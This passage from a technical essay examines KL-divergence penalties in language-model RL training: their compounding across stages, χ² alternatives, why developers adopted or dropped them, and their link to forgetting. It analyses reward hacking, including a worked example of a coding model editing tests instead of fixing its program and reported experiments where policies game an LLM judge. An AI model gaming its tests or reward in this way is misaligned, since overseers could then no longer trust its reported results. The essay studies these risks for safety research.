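Something similar happens to the penalised optimum. Each stage with the same proxy and the same β multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k stages give exactly the policy that a single stage would give at β/k. In the rice example, β = 5 was a cautious choice. Repeating it five times gives the β = 1 policy:

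| Stages at β = 5 | Confident and wrong | Expected true reward | KL from previous stage (nats) | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 29% | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 50% | −0.73 | 0.10 | 1.67 |

Each of the five stages stays within about 0.1 nats of its own reference policy. These distances add up to 0.26 nats, but the final policy is 1.67 nats from the original, so a developer can't find the total distance by adding them up.

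A moving reference is less risky if the reward model also changes. The rewards from different stages add up in the exponent, so three stages with three reward models are equivalent to one stage at β/3 with their average. Averaging partly cancels unrelated errors, but not errors that all the models share, such as a bias towards length. Moving the reference policy can also help by itself. Ackermann and colleagues found that it improved their summaries even with the original reward model.

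Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, avoid the compounding with an iterative method that, in every round, penalises distance from both the original reference policy and the previous round's policy. The first penalty keeps the density ratio relative to the original under roughly the same cap however many rounds there are, and the second keeps each step small.

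### Replacing KL divergence with χ² divergence

A penalty can also punish large density ratios more severely than KL does. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of the ratio under the trained policy, minus 1, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. A response that has become 50 times as probable therefore contributes 50 to the average instead of 3.9.

This makes it easier to relate the penalty to errors in the reward model. By a standard inequality,

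average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · root-mean-square error under ρ,

where the average on the left ignores signs. Developers can estimate the quantity on the right by testing the reward model on the reference policy's responses. This guarantee demands more than a quantilizer's but less than the KL bound. It still needs a finite mean squared error, which a sufficiently heavy tail would violate.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² divergence in a theory of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy had. This definition excludes rewards that had no positive correlation with the true reward to begin with, and it doesn't count a small improvement in true reward as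 hacking.

They prove that for any policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. If a policy makes the right-hand side positive, it can't be reward hacking.

In the rice example, the correlation is about 0.30. The policy that maximises the bound gives the correct answer 84 per cent of the time and the wrong one 16 per cent. Its guaranteed true reward is 0.42, and its actual true reward is 0.53. No KL penalty achieved more than 0.28, but the 0.3-quantilizer achieved 0.90.

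Estimating r is difficult, because rare errors are as hard to measure here as they are for a quantilizer. A developer who checked 100 of the reference policy's responses would have a 37 per cent chance of missing the wrong answer. If they missed it, the proxy would appear to have a correlation of 1. The developer would conclude from the bound that no penalty was needed, and the resulting policy would always give the wrong answer.

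Laidlaw and colleagues make a second change, which matters for agents that act over many steps. They compare how often two policies end up in each situation, known as the occupancy measure, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the choices the policies make in each situation. In their simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's choices but left the patient with very different glucose levels. For a chatbot that writes one response, the two comparisons are the same.

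They tested both changes in five settings. The figures below are median true rewards (higher is better) over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method.

| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
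| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as choices | 16.94 |

Occupancy here covers both situations and actions. When the team measured it over situations alone, KL did better than χ² on the pandemic task (−10.24 against −10.68). On the insulin task, nearly all the improvement came from switching to occupancy, and χ² added little.

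In RLHF, the scores under the χ² and KL penalties differed by 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Adding the KL penalty raised the score from 9.16 to 16.81. These results support using some penalty much more strongly than they support choosing χ² over KL for chatbots. The team also chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a developer could not do so easily.

### A one-line change to DPO

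Huang and colleagues apply χ² divergence to direct alignment. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's reward for a response, β · log(π/ρ), with β · (π/ρ + log(π/ρ)), which amounts to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, this lowers the cap on the optimal policy's density ratio, π/ρ, from about exp(R/β) to about 1 + R/β. When R/β = 10, the cap falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

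They illustrate the benefit with a prompt that has a safe answer worth 0.5 and two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All other answers are worth 0. The learner may confuse the two rare answers if the data never covers them. Suppose it does confuse them, and the reference policy gives the safe answer half the time and each rare answer once in 2,000. With the best possible β, the KL-penalised optimum gives the safe answer about 94 per cent of the time, while the mixed penalty raises this to over 99 per cent.

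They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average win rates over three runs against a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

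The first row shows no significant difference at the setting they consider standard for DPO. χPO did better when training went on longer or the penalty was weaker. Part of this advantage arises because χPO restrains the policy more at the same β. But a developer who doesn't know the right β in advance has good reason to prefer a method that is less sensitive to it.

Repairing the reward model may reduce the need for a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it avoids overrating unfamiliar responses. PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but the paper reports that the penalty was unnecessary with the pessimistic model.

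## Was the penalty designed as a safeguard? The claim of accident and the evidence of later practice

Some people who work on AI safety regard the KL penalty as a safeguard that the field adopted by accident. They say that developers added it because models trained without it wrote nonsense, and that it happened to work much like a quantilizer. Since nobody was seeking that benefit, developers might lose it without noticing if they drop the penalty or reset the reference policy at each stage of training.

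### What the developers had in mind

Policies trained without the penalty wrote gibberish in 2019, which supports the claim that the penalty was added to prevent nonsense. But Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 also gave distrust of the reward as a reason from the start, although neither team presented the penalty as a kind of quantilizer.

An earlier project fits the accident claim better. In 2017, Paul Christiano and others trained agents on human preferences, apparently without a KL penalty. They found that a reward model trained only on old judgments could lead to bizarre behaviour, and concluded that people needed to keep giving feedback during training. So seeing that a reward model could be exploited had not by itself led them to the penalty. But this is weak evidence, because their agents learned from scratch and had no sensible reference policy to stay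 near.

Christiano later joined the 2019 team, and in 2022 he seems to have explained his interest in the penalty in the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. The attribution rests on other commenters calling the writer of these comments Paul. To him, staying close to the original distribution felt "like more of a hack" than working out what people want and optimising that. He valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and makes it change "slowly enough for the reward model to keep up", and he said the aim was to avoid Goodhart effects.

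That is a safety reason, but it concerns how fast the policy changes, not how far it moves from the reference policy. If developers keep retraining the reward model on new judgments, as the 2019 team did for summaries, the policy can eventually end up far from the reference policy without going beyond what the reward model can judge. A trust region could also limit that speed. Another commenter, apparently Jacob Hilton, who worked with Gao on the 2022 overoptimisation experiments, made this point about policies that training has changed only a little. He wrote that with PPO tuned appropriately, developers could remove the penalty entirely, because PPO's own limits on each update control how fast the policy changes.

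A third commenter came close to the accident claim. They thought developers had included the penalty as "an optimisation hack to make sure it does well", and that its success might have revealed what people had wanted from alignment all along.

These comments show that people close to the work disagreed about the KL penalty's purpose three years after the 2019 team added it, but none is a recollection of why the team did so. The claim of accident seems right in that nobody set out to build a quantilizer, but it goes too far if it means that nobody was worried about the reward.

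### Why nonsense costs more than cheating

The claim also assumes that the penalty works like a quantilizer, but a limit on KL divergence restricts only an average and so constrains rare responses much less. In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one participant argued that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence, making gibberish unlikely but doing little to restrain a model's long-term plans. On this view, a model could still hack its reward in well-written paragraphs.

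Suppose a coding model receives a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests, and the KL penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.05. If the model writes 100 tokens of gibberish, each 1,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy, the log ratio is about 6.9 nats per token, or 690 nats for all 100. The penalty is 34.5, far more than the reward for passing the tests.

Now suppose the model edits the tests instead of fixing the program. The reference policy does this once in 1,000 attempts. If the trained policy always does it, and otherwise writes as the reference policy would in the same situation, the divergence is 6.9 nats for the whole response. The penalty is only 0.35, so cheating is worthwhile if the model has no way to pass with a smaller penalty. The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues exploited the same weakness.

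A model that can often pass honestly can earn the reward with a smaller KL penalty than it would incur by always cheating. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy under the penalty is exactly a quantilizer, and it keeps the reference policy's proportions among the passing responses. Suppose 20 per cent of the reference policy's attempts pass honestly and 0.1 per cent pass by cheating. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy passes almost every time and cheats about 0.5 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, a policy that always cheats scores as well as one that always passes honestly.

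On a task so hard that only 0.01 per cent of attempts pass honestly, the same penalty leads to a policy that cheats 91 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore protects best on tasks the model could already do, and much less on the hard tasks for which developers most want reinforcement learning.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes a similar point about another penalty, which discourages changes in the ratio between the probabilities of two responses that a checker accepts. Equal rewards do not show that the two responses are equally correct, and keeping the ratio fixed helps only if the reference policy's ratio was good.

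Training may not reach this optimum either. Dymetman warns that a low β tends to push real networks towards a few passing answers. Those answers may not be honest.

### What developers did when a rule replaced the reward model

Of the early reports on training with verifiable rewards, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the clearest safety argument for dropping the penalty. It argues that a rule-based reward stays valid however far the model moves from its starting point, so no penalty is needed to keep the model close to it.

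*DAPO* both drops the penalty and replaces the reward model with a rule, but it presents these as separate decisions. It drops the penalty because a reasoning model's distribution "can diverge significantly from the initial model", and it uses a rule because reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. The first argument is incomplete, since a large divergence can still be harmful. It makes more sense if the goal is to change the model a lot. The DAPO team started with a model that scored close to zero on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and trained it to score 50 per cent.

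The experiments don't show whether removing the penalty helped. The team started with a basic version of GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, and added five techniques one at a time. The score rose from 30 to 50, but removing the penalty was not one of the five techniques.

The team did run into problems that earlier researchers had used the penalty to control. Responses to the same prompt became nearly identical, so the team relaxed the clipping rule to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. A token with a probability of 0.01 could now rise to 0.0128 in one update before being clipped, instead of 0.012. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, so the team weighted every token equally in the loss, rather than every response, to make bad patterns in long responses count for more. Neither change used a pretrained model as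 a reference.

Lambert's RLHF Book lecture on regularisation describes more recent cases in which developers left out the penalty. The team behind GLM-5, a large open model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's training recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues tried a small penalty. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe.

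| Training recipe | KL penalty | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) | β = 0 | A rule can't go outside its valid range |
| *DAPO* (2025) | removed | Reasoning models can move far from their start |
| Visual-spatial reasoning study (2025) | β = 0.0001 | Training collapsed without it |
| GLM-5 (2026) | removed | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 (to 2026) | none | No reason reported in the lecture |
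| TMax (2026) | β = 0 | A small penalty softened collapses but lowered reward |
| open-instruct, a training library (2026) | β = 0.05 | A fixed setting; one public run used 0 |

That public run trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model directly from its base version, and the reward climbed over about a million episodes. The KL distance rose and then wandered, which Lambert considers healthy. He says people still watch it during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

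The coefficients in the table are hard to compare, partly because methods scale the reward differently. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. With a pass-or-fail reward, the gap between passing and failing becomes 2 when half the responses pass, but about 10 when 1 per cent do. At the 1 per cent pass rate, a β of 0.05 is about as strong as a β of 0.005 without the scaling. The penalty is again weakest on hard tasks, where responses that pass in an unusual way can easily outnumber those that pass legitimately.

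### How a penalty can slow learning

A small arithmetic experiment suggests why developers might want to remove the penalty even when it is still useful. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers and write out each step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it longer additions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

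Most errors occurred at a few "critical tokens", where the model had to process an extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. A mistake there nearly always made the final answer wrong. The reference policy was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. The ordinary KL penalty penalizes departures from the reference policy regardless of how uncertain that policy is.

Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty for each token by a measure of the reference policy's certainty, raised to a chosen power. The measure is 1 when the reference policy puts all its probability on one token and 0 when every token is equally likely. With a power of 10, for example, a certainty of 0.85 reduces the penalty to about a fifth of its original size.

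They tested this on a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and now had to add eight-digit numbers. The model did significantly better with the new penalty than with the ordinary one. With the ordinary penalty, its chance of getting two critical tokens right often rose and then returned to its starting level, and the team thought the penalty was probably pulling it back.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't test training without a penalty. Even with an exact reward, the team kept the penalty to preserve basic abilities such as structuring language, though it also limited some of the changes that would have increased the reward.

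### What the removals show about the penalty's purpose

If developers regarded the penalty only as protection against a bad reward, they would remove it only when they trusted the reward, and some have done so. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* says that developers have "always considered" the penalty necessary to prevent reward hacking with an ordinary reward model. Its method repairs the reward model first, partly so that training can reach good policies that the penalty would have excluded. Developers who follow this reasoning know they are removing a protection against reward hacking and think the repaired reward model replaces it.

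Lambert's overall explanation is similar. He says in the RLHF Book lecture that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, and that the penalty therefore has a smaller role. But the reasons he reports for particular systems concern speed, collapse and final reward. None of the reasons in the table concerns rare, severe harm that the reward fails to capture. The accident claim seems correct in this respect, because developers appear to have made decisions about the penalty without considering protection against such harm, which is a quantilizer's main benefit.

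The TMax team measured the trade-off of removing the KL penalty and accepted more severe collapses in exchange for a higher reward. A few well-known teams have removed the penalty, but that doesn't show that the whole field has abandoned it, particularly where developers still use learned reward models.

Restraints on training have regained popularity as models use tools over many turns, but the new ones address a different problem. The software that generates responses may assign slightly different probabilities to tokens than the software that trains the model, and the model may change while a long task is still running. In TMax, instability increased after about 10 model turns and did not appear in tasks with fewer than five. The GLM-5 and Kimi teams ignore tokens whose probabilities have drifted too far between generation and training. Like trust regions, these methods let the model move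 far from where it started.

### Tests with rewards that a model can game

The most direct test would train the same model with and without the penalty against a checker with a known loophole. The closest comparison here uses a language model as a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B that gave verdicts without reasoning first. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, then stood in for the true judge.

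The researchers had already seen severe reward hacking without a penalty. They then tried penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the stronger judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every setting. They consider this consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score. The result is somewhat less favourable to the penalty than that finding, though, because if the penalty acted like early stopping, the most heavily penalised policies should at least have been less damaged.

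The experiment shows that developers can include a KL penalty at an ordinary-looking strength and get little protection. It doesn't show that a KL penalty can never help, since a much larger coefficient would presumably have prevented the hacking, if only by keeping the policy from changing.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses idealised training against a faulty checker, where every step follows the exact gradient. In this case, the penalty does limit the policy's distance from the reference policy. Training starts at the reference policy, where the divergence is zero, and each step can only increase the pass rate minus β times the divergence. The divergence therefore never exceeds the gain in pass rate divided by β.

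If the pass rate starts at 20 per cent and β is 0.05, that limit is 0.8/0.05 = 16 nats. At 16 nats, every response from the policy could be of a kind that the reference policy gives once in about nine million attempts. At β = 0.0001, the limit is 8,000 nats. The bound is mathematically sound, but at coefficients like these it allows the policy to exploit almost any loophole.

Resetting the reference policy, the other way of losing the protection, has worked surprisingly well. In theory, training in several stages with a reset between them is equivalent to training in one stage with a weaker penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the proxy reward after several resets was about what this predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher than in a single stage. The paper suggests that the difference comes from the path training takes, which a calculation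 of the final optimum ignores. This is evidence that resets need not make responses worse on average, but it doesn't address rare disasters, which can become much more likely while barely changing the average.

### Low divergence as protection against forgetting

A newer reason for keeping KL divergence low is to limit forgetting, which has little to do with the reward. A model trained on a new task often gets worse at things it could do before. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, argues that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model moves in KL divergence, regardless of the training method.

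The main experiment compared models trained on a new task, some by reinforcement learning and some by supervised learning from example answers. The team measured how far each model diverged from the original on prompts from the new task, and how much performance it lost on older tasks. According to Lambert, the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. He finds this surprising because the measurement uses no data from the older tasks. A developer could use the divergence to estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

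Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised learning. The team attributes this to training on the model's own responses, which tends to lead reinforcement learning to a policy close to the original among those that solve the task. Suppose a model answers a new kind of question correctly in style A 30 per cent of the time, correctly in style B 1 per cent of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning that raises accuracy to 99 per cent might keep the original ratio of A to B. Supervised learning on examples that all use style B might produce a model that answers correctly in style B 99 per cent of the time. The two models would be equally accurate, but their KL divergences from the original would be about 2.6 nats with reinforcement learning and 4.5 with supervised learning.

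Those figures use forward KL, and according to the RLHF Book lecture, so does the measurement in *RL's Razor*. The usual penalty uses reverse KL, which is barely affected by responses that the model has stopped giving. A strong correlation between forgetting and forward KL is therefore only indirect support for penalising reverse KL.

The lecture also reports an experiment by Chu and others (2025), who trained models to navigate with absolute directions, such as north, and tested them with relative ones, such as left. Accuracy was 80.8 per cent before training, 91.8 per cent after reinforcement learning and 1.3 per cent after supervised learning. Lambert takes this as evidence that learning from the model's own responses already acts as a restraint. If so, the forgetting argument is a reason to care about KL divergence, but some developers may keep it low enough without adding a penalty.

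*RL's Razor* acknowledges that nobody yet knows why larger shifts on a new task disrupt older abilities. It tested moderately sized language models and toy models, so the relationship may not hold for the largest language models. It also didn't study a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the model keeps generating responses during training but learns partly from older ones.

Reducing forgetting is a purpose that passes the exact-reward test. A model trained with an arithmetic checker that never makes a mistake could get full marks and still lose its ability to use French, because its arithmetic answers would not reveal the loss. Staying close to the original model might prevent this, even though the reward has no error for the policy to exploit.

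The lost French could count as a kind of Goodhart effect if the developer really wants a model that is good at everything, because the arithmetic score would then be a proxy for that goal. The fault would be in the choice of prompts, though, rather than in how the reward scores answers. Adding French prompts with a suitable reward would fix it more directly than the KL penalty, much as Ouyang and colleagues added a separate term to protect InstructGPT's older abilities.
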